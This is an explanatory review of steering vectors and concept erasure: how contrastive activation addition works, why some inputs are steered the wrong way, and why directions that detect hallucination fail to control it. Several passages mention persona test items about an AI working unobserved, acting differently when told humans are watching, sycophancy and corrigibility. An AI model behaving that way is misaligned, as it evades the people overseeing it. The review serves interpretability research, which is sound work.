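# Failed steering vector interventions and the assumptions they violate

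## What steering vectors and concept edits do, and what they assume

A steering vector is a list of numbers added to a language model's internal state while the model runs, to make some behaviour more or less likely. A concept edit removes or alters a concept inside a model. Developers of image generators use concept edits, for example, to stop a model from producing explicit material or copying a protected style. Both techniques are attractive because they take less computation than retraining on new data and target one thing at a time. Both also fail fairly often, and understanding why requires knowing what they change in the model and what they assume about it.

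### Inside a language model

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every position, drawing on the vectors at earlier positions. After the last layer, the model converts the result into a probability for every possible next token. The vector at one layer for one position is called an activation. Llama 2 7B Chat, an openly available model from Meta used in much of the steering research, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation.

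Each layer of a transformer reads from a running sum, the residual stream, and adds its output to that sum rather than replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. This makes steering possible, because researchers can add a vector to the stream just as a layer does. Anything added stays there unless a later layer deletes it. Elhage and colleagues did see hints that some components read information and write its negative back, apparently to free up room.

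### The CAA recipe

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, start from multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows a behaviour and the other its opposite. For short-sightedness, a question might offer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. The model reads each question twice, once with the letter of the impatient answer at the end and once with the letter of the patient one. The experimenter records the activation at the answer letter both times, subtracts, and averages over all the questions:

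$$v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,\,c^+,\,c^-)\in D}\left[a_L(p,c^+) - a_L(p,c^-)\right]$$

Here $D$ is the set of questions, $p$ a question, $c^+$ and $c^-$ its two answers, and $a_L$ the activation at layer $L$. The question is the same in both runs, so whatever the model computes about the question alone should cancel and leave the behaviour. (The letter differs too. It cancels only if "A" and "B" stand for the behaviour about equally often.)

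Steering is then one addition, at every position after the user's prompt:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $h$ is the activation, $v$ the steering vector and $\alpha$ the steering strength. A negative $\alpha$ pushes away from the behaviour.

Suppose activations had three numbers instead of thousands, and two question pairs gave the differences (0.6, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.4, 1.1, −0.1). Their average is $v$ = (0.5, 1, 0), since the third entries cancel. With a strength of 2, steering adds 2$v$ to the activation $h$ = (2, −1, 0.5), giving (3, 1, 0.5). We can measure how much of the behaviour an activation contains by multiplying each entry by the matching entry of $v$ and summing the results. For $h$, this gives 0 before steering and 2.5 after. An activation of (4, 1, 0) starts at 3 and ends at 5.5. Steering adds the same amount in both cases, and *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) criticises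 CAA for ignoring how much of the behaviour is already present, because the same strength can then leave two inputs with different amounts of it.

Researchers choose the layer and strength by trial and error. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer at strengths of 1 and −1 on 50 held-out questions per behaviour. Layer 13 and its neighbours worked best in the 7-billion-parameter model, and layer 14 or 15 usually worked best in the 13-billion one. They then tried other strengths at the layer they had picked.

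### Other sources of directions

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from activations by taking a weighted sum of their numbers. Its weights form a vector of the same length as an activation, so one can add them to the residual stream. The best-known example is a small model that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that linear probes told black stones from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but told "my" stones from "your" stones with 99%. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) reports that adding or subtracting the probes' directions changed the moves the model predicted. So the method can work very well, provided the experimenter has correctly guessed which property the model represents.

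A sparse autoencoder removes the need to guess in advance. It is a second network, trained to rebuild activations from a few active parts, and each part (a "feature") has a direction. Researchers look at which texts activate a feature, name it, and turn it up. Anthropic found a Golden Gate Bridge feature in its Claude 3 Sonnet model this way, and raising it steered the model's text towards the bridge. Features have a mixed record as a general source of steering vectors. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 comparison in which features did worse than both averaged differences and trained vectors, and a later study that got better results by choosing features more carefully.

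Gradient descent can find a steering vector by optimizing it directly. The experimenter picks a desired output, measures how far the model is from producing it, and adjusts the vector in small steps until the error is low. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) describes work from 2022 in which this search found vectors that made an unmodified model reproduce chosen sentences almost perfectly. Each new vector needs a new search. A successful search doesn't show that the model uses the vector's direction for the concept, because the search can find any direction that produces the output.

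### Image models and concept erasure

Text-to-image diffusion models make a picture by removing noise. In training, the model is given compressed codes of real images with random noise mixed in, and learns to predict the noise. *A-STAR* (2023) describes how such a model generates an image. It encodes the prompt as vectors, draws a code of pure noise, removes a little of the noise at each of many steps, and decodes the result into a picture. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) introduced working on compressed codes instead of pixels, which reduced the computation enough to make this practical.

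The prompt enters at every step through cross-attention, which *Imagine yourself* (2024) writes as

$$\text{Attn}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The queries $Q$ come from the half-finished image. The model computes the keys $K$ and values $V$ by multiplying the encoded prompt by two learned weight matrices, and $d$ is the length of a key. For each region of the image, the model compares the region's query with every word's key, converts the matches into attention weights that sum to one, and uses them to average the words' values. Each word's attention weights form a map over the image, and *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) displays such maps for "bear" and "bird". Cross-attention is therefore an obvious place to try to cut the link between a word and what the model draws for it.

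One way to erase a concept is to edit the model's weights. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) names the main methods. Erased Stable Diffusion trains the model further with guidance away from the concept, while Concept Ablation trains it to treat the concept as a more generic one. Other methods skip most of the training and calculate new cross-attention matrices directly. The change is saved in the model file, so every copy of the file includes it. Each concept usually needs a separate round of optimisation, and the training encourages the model to keep everything else intact but does not enforce this.

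The alternative is to intervene at run time and leave the weights unchanged. *Semantic Surgery* (2025) subtracts a vector for the unwanted concept from the encoded prompt before the first denoising step, which is in effect negative steering. Other methods alter the denoising steps. The practical weakness of run-time methods is that a user who controls the software can switch them off, as *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (2026) points out.

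### Five kinds of failure

An intervention can have no effect, have the opposite effect, cause a side effect, degrade the output, or work at first and then lose its effect as the model recovers. The original CAA paper reports mostly successes, but it includes examples of the first four problems.

Steering with the refusal vector had almost no effect on Llama 2 7B Chat's average score for refusing requests when it answered open questions. On a scale up to 10, the score was 4.60 with the vector subtracted and 4.62 both without steering and with the vector added.

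Adding a steering vector may have the opposite of its intended effect. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding the vector for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) lowered the average probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.60. With only 50 questions, that drop could be noise. Where the opposite effect is real, increasing the vector's strength won't fix it and may make it worse.

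As a side effect, subtracting the hallucination vector lowered the probability of correct answers on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, from 0.63 to 0.57. The test offered two options per question, so guessing scores 0.50, and the drop removed nearly half of the margin over guessing. Panickssery and colleagues, though, consider changes of this size insignificant.

Human readers and GPT-4, which did the scoring, both judged the text to be worse at larger steering strengths, so the experimenters capped the strength.

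Steering can take effect at first, but then later layers or later words return the model to what it was doing. A test that scores a single answer letter is unlikely to detect this recovery.

Concept edits fit the same scheme. Damage to related concepts is a side effect of the erasure. If a reworded prompt still elicits the erased concept, the erasure had no effect on that prompt.

### Eight assumptions

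For an intervention to do what its label promises, some or all of the following must hold:

1. Positive and negative examples of a behaviour separate along one direction.
2. The direction that detects a behaviour also controls it.
3. The effect is specific to the named concept, so an equally large push in an unrelated direction would not produce it.
4. Behaviours are independent of each other, so steering one leaves the rest alone.
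5. Effects grow in step with steering strength, and the effects of several vectors add up.
6. The chosen layer is the right one, and the choice carries over to other models.
7. Later computation leaves the change in place.
8. A concept coincides with its name, so erasing the word erases the thing and nothing besides.

Not every method depends on all of these assumptions. A vector found by gradient descent can work even if the examples don't separate neatly, and the assumption that a concept is the same as its name matters mostly for erasure.

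### Where the assumptions come from

Most of these ideas go back to word vectors. In 2013 researchers noticed that the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" was close to the difference between "man" and "woman", as if gender were a direction one could add. The pattern was less consistent than its fame suggests. Lee and colleagues note that one popular set of word vectors solved 75% of such analogies on one test and under 30% on a larger one. Image researchers also made generated faces smile by adding a "smile" direction, and in 2017 researchers found that a single unit in a text model controlled the sentiment of what it wrote.

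In 2022 a group at Anthropic stated the idea in general form, as the hypothesis that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space (the linear representation hypothesis). In the same work, they proposed that networks store more features than they have dimensions. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) explains that the directions can then be only almost perpendicular, so they interfere with each other slightly. The best-known version of the hypothesis therefore does not imply that behaviours are independent.

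Turner and colleagues subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love", a single pair of prompts, and used the difference to make a model continue a hateful opening with affectionate text. With a wedding vector at the best layer of GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model, more than 90% of continuations mentioned weddings, against about 2% without it. CAA extended the approach to seven behaviours, including corrigibility (accepting correction), where adding the vector raised the probability of the answer matching that behaviour from 0.57 to 0.83 in the 13-billion-parameter model. It also provided evidence that directions transfer. A vector from layer 13 worked at other layers too, and even better at some earlier ones, but its effect fell steeply around layer 17. Vectors from the base version of Llama 2 also steered the chat version, which is evidence of transfer only between closely related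 models.

Theoretical work appeared at about the same time. Veitch (2023), in *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, called the hypothesis widely believed folk wisdom and said that the harder problem was to work out what it meant. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, separated three meanings: a concept's word pairs all differ along one direction, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a vector can change it without changing other concepts. They proved that the three are connected. Under their definitions, adding more of a concept's vector steadily raises the probability of that concept and doesn't change the probability of any concept that can vary independently of it, as French versus English can vary independently of male versus female. This result seems to justify several of the assumptions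 behind steering, namely that a concept that can be detected can also be controlled, that the effect is specific to that concept, and that it grows with the strength of the intervention.

It justifies them only for a vector that meets the definition, which already requires the direction to be irrelevant to the other concepts. Averaging activations over a few hundred questions doesn't guarantee such a vector. Lee and colleagues also note that the proof covers only the last layer, whereas experimenters mostly steer in the middle layers, where steering works best for reasons nobody has yet explained.

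Two of the eight assumptions have different origins. The assumption that a change stays in place fits the view of the residual stream as a sum in which information persists by default. The assumption that a concept coincides with its name is natural for text-to-image models, which are prompted in words and compute an attention map over the image for each word.

The hypothesis has a strong version (all features are directions) and a weak one (some are). Counterexamples such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle, refute the strong version. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of the features it covers. Even so, the phrase appeared in 11 new papers in 2023 and 447 in 2025, and Lee and colleagues find that many of these papers use the hypothesis to justify a linear method without testing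 it. They propose that anyone making such a claim name the model, layer, feature and data. They also want researchers to say whether they mean that the feature can be read from the activations, which probe accuracy supports, or that the model uses the feature to produce its output, which steering depends on.

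## Persona steering that pushes some inputs the wrong way

The original CAA results were mostly averages over many questions, and an average can rise even when steering pushes the model the wrong way on a large minority of questions. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to measure the effect on each question separately. They call an input anti-steerable if the vector has the opposite of its intended effect on that input. In several of their 40 datasets, almost half the inputs were anti-steerable.

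Later work attributes these failures to violations of the first assumption behind steering, that positive and negative examples of a behaviour separate along one direction. The evidence is good enough to predict which behaviours will steer badly, but much weaker at showing why they do.

### One slope per question

Most of the datasets come from a collection of questions that a language model wrote to test other models' personality, opinions and risky inclinations. Each dataset covers one behaviour. A typical question gives a statement, such as that working unobserved is a better way to reach one's goals, and asks whether the model would say it. The options are "Yes" and "No", labelled A and B in random order. Tan and colleagues built a vector from 40% of the questions, used 10% to choose the layer and tested on the rest. They used Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, both now several generations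 old.

They measured behaviour with logits, the raw scores that a model gives each possible next token before it converts them to probabilities. The measure is the lead of the answer that matches the behaviour over the one that doesn't:

$$m = \text{logit}(c^+) - \text{logit}(c^-)$$

They steered at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, plotted $m$ against strength and fitted a straight line, whose slope is the steerability. A slope of 2 means that each extra unit of strength adds 2 to the lead of the matching answer. An input with a negative slope is anti-steerable.

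Slopes varied widely within every dataset. Slopes for willingness to accept a new, equally harmless goal clustered around one high value. Those for short-sightedness formed two separate clusters, and in some datasets one of the clusters was below zero. Other behaviours hardly moved. The choice of layer doesn't seem to be the reason, since a second search over all layers, using the worst datasets, found the same best layer for nearly all of those datasets.

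Increasing the steering strength doesn't solve the problem either. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) reports that steering at ordinary strengths had little effect on about a quarter of prompts. It calls these prompts anti-steerable too, although the vector barely affects them rather than having the opposite effect. A strength of 8 moved almost all of them, but the model's text often went off topic or became incoherent.

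### The answer letter

Tan and colleagues suspected that some vectors had captured an incidental feature of the question format instead of the behaviour. Suppose a vector adds 1 to the lead of whichever answer is labelled B, and only 0.3 to the lead of the answer that matches the behaviour. The slope is then 1.3 when the matching answer is B and −0.7 when it is A. If the matching answer is B half the time, the average slope is 0.3, so the vector seems to work. But half the inputs are anti-steerable, and the slopes fall into two clusters.

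The effect was milder in the real datasets. Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters, and also "Yes" and "No" where those were the options, so neither should have favoured one side in the training data, but steerability still depended on both. The goal-change dataset was easier to steer when B was the matching answer, and one of the self-awareness datasets was easier when A was. "Yes" was generally easier to steer towards than "No", with many exceptions.

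This bias affects how far steering moves the answer, whereas language models' familiar habit of favouring one letter affects their answers before any steering. Recalibrating the logits can correct that habit but not this bias, which balancing the data had also failed to remove. Tan and colleagues don't establish how the bias survives the balancing.

The letter and the "Yes"/"No" wording account for a large share of the variation between inputs in some datasets, but for little of it in others, where most of the variation remains unexplained.

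### Under a different prompt

A developer would normally build a vector once and then use it with prompts that other people write. To imitate this, Tan and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, such as "You believe you are being watched by humans." They put it either in the system message, where a developer gives standing instructions, or at the start of the user's message. In the hardest conditions, they built the vector with a system message that encouraged the behaviour and applied it with a user message that discouraged it, or the reverse.

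Datasets that steered well under the original prompt tended to steer well under the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. This only shows that the datasets stayed in roughly the same order. The effects were weaker on average under the new prompts, especially for Qwen. Vectors also transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts (the gap in behaviour correlated with transfer success at −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen). This is a problem because people mostly want to steer a model toward behaviour it doesn't already show.

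The changed prompts are also a harder test of the linear representation hypothesis than the original ones, because the hypothesis requires one direction to work everywhere. Almost any smooth function is roughly linear over a short enough range, so success on questions similar to the training questions shows only that the model is roughly linear near those questions.

The same behaviours also tended to be easy or hard to steer in both Llama and Qwen, with a rank correlation of 0.77, and Tan and colleagues found high correlations again when they added Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 70B. They concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset rather than the model. If so, it should be detectable in the activations used to make the vector, before any steering is done.

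### Pairs that disagree

Braun looks for it there in a thesis and in a shorter paper on the same experiments with Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat at layer 13 on 36 of the persona datasets, using 250 question pairs to build each vector and 500 questions to test it.

Write $\Delta_i$ for the activation difference that question $i$ contributes to the CAA vector $v$. Directional agreement is the average cosine between these differences and the vector:

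$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\Delta_i \cdot v}{\|\Delta_i\|\,\|v\|}$$

Suppose three pairs have differences of (1, 0), (1, 0.2) and (−1, 0.2). The steering vector is their mean, about (0.33, 0.13). The differences have cosines of about 0.93, 0.98 and −0.84 with this vector, so the third points mostly against it. The agreement is the average of the three cosines, about 0.36. If a new question resembles the third pair, adding the vector will probably move the model away from the behaviour.

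Disagreement also shortens the vector, since opposing differences cancel. The three differences in the example have an average length of 1.01, and their mean has a length of 0.36, a ratio of 2.8. Braun found ratios near 2 in the most steerable datasets and above 4 in the least steerable ones. After adjusting for average length, Braun found that the lengths of the differences varied about equally in more and less steerable datasets. This suggests that the problem is the direction of the differences, and that a better choice of steering strength wouldn't fix it.

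Separability is the other half of the diagnosis. Draw a line through the average positive activation and the average negative one, which is the line along which CAA pushes, and find where each activation falls on it. The discriminability index $d'$ divides the gap between the two groups by their spread:

$$d' = \frac{|m_+ - m_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(s_+^2 + s_-^2)}}$$

Here $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the average positions of the positive and negative examples on the line, and $s_+$ and $s_-$ are their standard deviations. With averages of 1 and −1 and standard deviations of 0.5, $d'$ is 4, and about 2% of the examples lie on the wrong side of the midpoint if both groups are bell-shaped. With standard deviations of 2, $d'$ is 1 and about 31% do. An activation's position on the line is then a poor indicator of which answer it came from, and there is less reason to expect a push along the line to change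 the answer.

Across the 36 datasets, higher agreement and higher $d'$ each correlated with a better steerability rank, a larger average effect and a smaller share of anti-steerable inputs. All six correlations were statistically significant. In the six most steerable datasets, steering increased the matching answer's lead by 2.1 to 3.2 on average, and 10% to 23% of inputs moved the wrong way. In the six least steerable, about half of inputs moved the wrong way, and for some versions of the vector even the average effect was negative.

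Braun regards the answer-letter bias as one instance of this disagreement. The two-number example can illustrate this, with the first number standing for the letter and the second for the behaviour. With balanced letters, half the differences look like (1, 0.2) and half like (−1, 0.2). The letter cancels in the average, so the vector is (0, 0.2), which is exactly the behaviour, yet every pair has a cosine of only about 0.2 with it. A vector can therefore point the right way even when agreement is low, if it is very short compared with everything else that varies between the two answers.

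### Seven ways to write the training prompts

The training questions may fail to bring out the behaviour. Braun and colleagues tested this by varying three ingredients in the training prompts: an answer letter already filled in (the standard recipe), an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. They tried all seven combinations with at least one ingredient, always testing on the same plain questions.

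None of the seven prompt types clearly produced better steering vectors than the others. Each type moved the average in the intended direction but pushed many inputs the wrong way, from 29% to 43% of all inputs depending on the type, and from 3% to 50% in individual datasets. Yet vectors for the same behaviour were often very different, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. In the thesis, Braun concludes that each prompt type gives a different linear approximation to something nonlinear, and that better training data probably can't fix this.

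The results from the seven prompts are also hard to reconcile with this diagnosis. The instructions and worked examples raised directional agreement. With an instruction and no letter filled in, ten pairs produced nearly the same vector as the full set in most datasets, with a cosine above 0.95. These vectors didn't steer better than the standard ones, though they should have if agreement among the pairs makes a vector reliable.

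There are two ways to defend the diagnosis. First, every positive prompt in a dataset contains the same instruction, and so does every negative prompt, so the differences may agree mostly because of the instructions' wording, with the behaviour contributing little. Second, the test questions end where the model is about to give its letter, which is the format of the standard recipe, and Braun admits this may favour vectors made with that recipe. Both defences are plausible, but they also imply that high agreement can come from something other than a good representation of the behaviour, so a developer who changes the prompts can't rely on a high score alone.

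The seven vectors for a behaviour tended to do well or badly on the same datasets, but much less consistently on the same questions. Vectors made from worked examples alone often did relatively well where the others did badly. If the cause of failure were fixed in how the model represents the behaviour, the vectors should fail on more of the same inputs.

### Signal and noise in six models

Braun's results come from one model. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, repeated the exercise with six newer ones, two each from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. They used 38 datasets: 26 on personas, 5 on truthfulness and 7 on safety. Their main measure is a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR):

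$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\|v\|^2}{\text{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \text{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

The numerator is the squared length of the steering vector. The denominator adds up the variance of the positive and negative activations over all their dimensions. $\Sigma^+$ and $\Sigma^-$ are the covariance matrices, and the trace, Tr, sums the variances on the diagonal. SNR is similar to $d'$, but it includes the spread in every direction rather than only along the steering line.

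The correlation between SNR and steerability ranged from 0.69 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.82 in Gemma 3 12B. Directional agreement correlated with steerability nearly as strongly, at 0.63 to 0.82, and its rank correlation was very slightly higher than SNR's in all six models. A measure of how many dimensions the differences occupy predicted steerability much less well.

Each data point in these correlations is one dataset at one layer, so SNR might only distinguish good layers from bad ones, or easy datasets from hard ones. Bhattarai and Alhanai removed the average effect of each layer, and the correlation over all models was 0.74. When they instead removed the average effect of each dataset, the correlation was again 0.74, although the rank correlation fell to 0.56. SNR therefore helps predict both which behaviours will steer and at which layer a given behaviour will steer best. The number of data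 points overstates the evidence, since neighbouring layers of one dataset are hardly independent.

SNR and steerability may be related partly because both increase with the length of the steering vector. That length is the numerator of SNR, and steerability is the effect per unit of strength, where one unit adds the whole vector. Bhattarai and Alhanai tested the two halves of the ratio separately on the persona datasets, and the full ratio predicted steerability better than either half in every model except Qwen 3 4B, so length alone doesn't explain the relationship. The objection also applies less to Braun's link with the share of anti-steerable inputs, because a longer vector in the same direction makes a shift larger but, to a first approximation, doesn't change its sign.

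### A test with a known answer

In a real model, nobody knows the true direction of a behaviour, or whether it has one. Bhattarai and Alhanai therefore made artificial activations in which they had put the direction themselves. Each activation was a sum

$$x = \alpha v_0 + \sum_i \beta_i v_i$$

where $v_0$ is the target direction and the $v_i$ are other features, of which between 20 and 120 were active at once. Positive examples contained slightly more of $v_0$ on average than negative ones. The experimenters then applied the CAA recipe and measured the cosine between the resulting vector and $v_0$. They repeated this 6,000 times, varying the number of dimensions, the number of features and how far the features overlapped.

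SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with recovery of the true direction, −0.33 with the number of active features, and −0.01 with the largest overlap between any two features. On this evidence, a high SNR suggests that averaging has found the right direction, but it doesn't indicate that there is little overlap between the model's features.

The 0.91 is limited evidence about real models. A wider gap between positive and negative examples raises SNR and also makes $v_0$ easier to recover, so the two were bound to rise together as the experimenters varied the gap. The experimenters also didn't steer anything, because the artificial activations don't feed into a model that produces answers. And since the target direction exists by construction, the test can't show whether "short-sightedness" has one in Llama. A low SNR in a real model could mean that CAA has estimated a real direction badly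 or that no single direction exists. Cleaner pairs might help in the first case but won't in the second. Braun found that about 150 pairs were enough for a stable vector in most datasets, so a shortage of examples is probably not the main problem.

### Prediction and cause

Both groups of researchers say their evidence is correlational. Braun suggests that separability and steerability may both result from a coherent linear representation of the behaviour. To show that separability itself makes steering work, an experiment would have to change separability while holding the behaviour fixed. The instructions and worked examples came closest to doing this for directional agreement, but steering didn't improve.

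The kind of separability matters too. Braun also trained two ordinary classifiers on the activations, and they could split the positive from the negative examples with little or no overlap even in datasets that steered badly. One might conclude that the model represents these behaviours clearly and that CAA simply picks the wrong direction. But a classifier with 4,096 numbers per activation can split 1,000 examples almost however one labels them, and Braun measured the split on the same examples that had trained the classifiers. Clean separation along some direction is therefore weak evidence. (Even perfect separation on fresh examples doesn't guarantee that steering will work, as the case of errors that a probe detects but steering doesn't correct will show.)

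All of these results come from CAA on multiple-choice questions. In the one comparable test on free text, *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025), Llama 3.1 8B was steered towards 50 behaviours, from personality traits to impressions of famous scientists, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers. The separation between positive and negative examples had no relationship with the score (a correlation of −0.05). This is limited evidence against $d'$ and SNR, because the paper measured separation as a raw difference, ignoring the spread within each group, which both $d'$ and SNR take into account. The scores also measured how strongly a trait appeared, not how much steering had added to it. Still, nobody has shown that $d'$ or SNR predicts success in free text, which is what most users of steering care about.

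*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tested a rival predictor. It applied the model's final step, which turns the last activation into a next-token prediction, to activations from earlier layers and measured how often the right answer came out. At its best layer, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with steering success over 24 simple concepts in five models. Steering failed for the concepts that were present in the activations but not in a form the final step could read. This suggests that a direction has to line up with the model's output as well as separate the examples. Billa tested single-word facts, such as which continent a place is on, so the result may not carry over to personas.

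Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, instead attribute anti-steering to sharp directions, in which a tiny change to the steering vector causes a large and erratic change in the output. Only 1% to 5% of the squared length of a typical CAA vector lay along these directions. Steering with that part alone pushed 53% to 100% of inputs the wrong way, depending on the model, task and layer. When they removed it from the vector, free-text steering improved in all 25 conditions they tried, on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

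Unlike the correlations, this evidence comes from an intervention. They changed one thing about the vector and the results improved. But a rate of 53% is barely worse than chance, and they built each vector from only 20 pairs, far fewer than Braun needed for a stable vector on the persona questions. Some of what they removed may therefore have been noise that a larger sample would have averaged away. Still, the cleaned vector had a cosine above 0.97 with the original, and a change that small would barely affect directional agreement. If the improvement holds up on the persona datasets, disagreement between pairs can't be the only reason that inputs go the wrong way.

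## Errors that a probe detects but steering does not correct

The second assumption behind steering is that the direction that detects a behaviour also controls it. The Othello model fits this assumption, since adding the probes' directions changed the moves it predicted. Two papers from 2026 describe exceptions. In the first, a small model's activations separate real things from invented ones perfectly, yet adding the direction that separates them makes the model invent more. In the second, a probe partly recognises one type of wrong answer to medical questions, but none of the steering vectors tested made the model more accurate.

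Both papers also explain the failure in terms of geometry. The failures are fairly well documented, but the explanations are much less secure.

### Questions about things that don't exist

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, on 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 matching questions about real ones. The model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things.

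The probe took as input the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. From layer 5 onwards, its AUC was 1.000 on questions left out of its training. AUC is the probability that a random example from one group scores higher than a random example from the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Cruder signals also worked. The length of the name's vector before the first layer was enough to sort 83% of the questions correctly. So part of the difference lies in the names themselves, and a model can encode that a name is unusual without encoding that it lacks the answer. Galeone and colleagues reply that one attention head (a component that moves information between positions) also separated obscure real things from famous ones, with an AUC of 0.993. This doesn't settle the question, because obscure names are also unusual.

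The difference in means, which is the average activation for one group minus the average for the other, also gave a direction with an AUC of 1.000. Adding this direction made the model refuse less and fabricate more. The paper doesn't report the rates or the effect of subtracting the direction. Amplifying by as much as 50 times a sparse autoencoder feature that responds to unrecognised names produced no extra refusals. Switching off the 500 most discriminating neurons in one layer didn't change the model's behaviour either.

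Galeone and colleagues then built directions from the model's output weights. A model scores each possible next token by multiplying its last activation by that token's row of these weights, so adding the row to the activation raises the token's score. For a refusal direction, they averaged the rows for "No", "cannot", "doesn't" and "I" and subtracted the average for "The", "Yes", "is" and "It". For a second detecting direction, they subtracted confident openings such as "The" and "Paris" from cautious ones such as "Unfortunately". This hand-picked direction separated invented things from real ones almost perfectly. Steering with it at a strength of 15 in layers 20 to 25 also reduced fabrication from about 70% to about 40%, without causing any refusals on questions about real things.

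### What the cosines mean

The hand-picked detecting direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the refusal direction, and the difference in means had a cosine of −0.06, so both were nearly perpendicular to it. Two unrelated directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, positive or negative. The two detecting directions were also nearly perpendicular to each other, with a cosine of 0.11, so neither can be called the direction that detects invented things.

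This value was between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models from three families, and it was the same to three decimal places in Gemma before and after instruction tuning. Galeone and colleagues take this stability as a sign that models learn detection and action as separate computations during pretraining.

A simpler explanation is that the word lists overlap. Both directions raise "I" and lower "The", but they push "It" opposite ways. If all the rows had the same length and were perpendicular to each other, this overlap would give a cosine of $0.05/\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.5}$, or 0.11. Real rows aren't perpendicular, so the close match with 0.12 may be partly coincidence. Still, using the same lists for every model could easily produce a similar cosine in all of them.

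The −0.06 doesn't depend on overlapping lists, but it is little help in predicting whether a behaviour can be steered, as a second behaviour shows. When asked for JSON, a data format that here begins with a curly bracket, Gemma always wrapped it in the marks for a code block. Galeone and colleagues subtracted the row for the code-block mark from the row for the bracket. The resulting direction detected which format the model was about to use, and adding it at a strength of 3.5 removed the marks from every answer. None of 100 random directions of the same length did this.

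The apparent cosine of 1 for format comes from comparing a vector with itself. When Galeone and colleagues instead built a format direction from activations, as they had for invented things, its cosine with the direction that steers format perfectly was near zero. They conclude that the cosine doesn't predict steerability.

They suggest asking instead whether the direction that controls a behaviour also detects it. The format direction detects format with an AUC of about 1, while the refusal direction separates invented from real things with an AUC of only about 0.7. This compares only two behaviours, and format is unusually easy because it depends on a single token, which the vector makes more likely.

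### A rotation of 15 degrees

If the detecting and refusing directions are almost perpendicular, one might get the benefits of both by turning one towards the other:

$$d_{\text{rot}}(\theta) = \cos\theta\; d_{\text{det}} + \sin\theta\; d_{\perp}$$

$d_{\text{det}}$ is the hand-picked detecting direction, and $d_{\perp}$ is the part of the refusal direction perpendicular to $d_{\text{det}}$. At 15°, their weights are 0.97 and 0.26, which raises the cosine with the refusal direction from 0.12 to about 0.37.

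Galeone and colleagues tried the rotated direction on 115 new questions. Refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones, such as the Treaty of Valmora. The model wrongly refused one of the 55 questions about real things.

These figures compare the rotated direction with no steering, so they don't show whether the rotation itself helped. The only evidence on that is an earlier trial with 20 questions about invented things. The model refused 12 of them without steering, 17 with the unrotated direction, 18 with the 15° rotation and 16 with the perpendicular part of the refusal direction alone. The one-question difference between the rotated and unrotated directions is too small to be evidence for the rotation. The trial also suggests that the hand-picked detecting direction controls refusal about as well as the refusal direction does, despite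 the cosine of 0.12. The difference in means was the direction that failed to control the model.

### Which examples went into the average

Steering with a difference-in-means vector can make a model decline to answer more often. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, asked three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters 4,000 factual questions and allowed "I don't know" as an answer. They sampled six answers to each question. Their vector was the average activation for questions with no correct answer among the six, minus the average for the rest.

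Adding the steering vector turned many wrong answers into "I don't know". Abstentions rose by 18 to 44 percentage points on inconsistent errors, where the model rarely repeated the same wrong answer, but by only 2 to 5 points where it kept giving the same one. Random directions with the same side effect on unrelated text raised abstentions by 1 to 9 points on the inconsistent errors.

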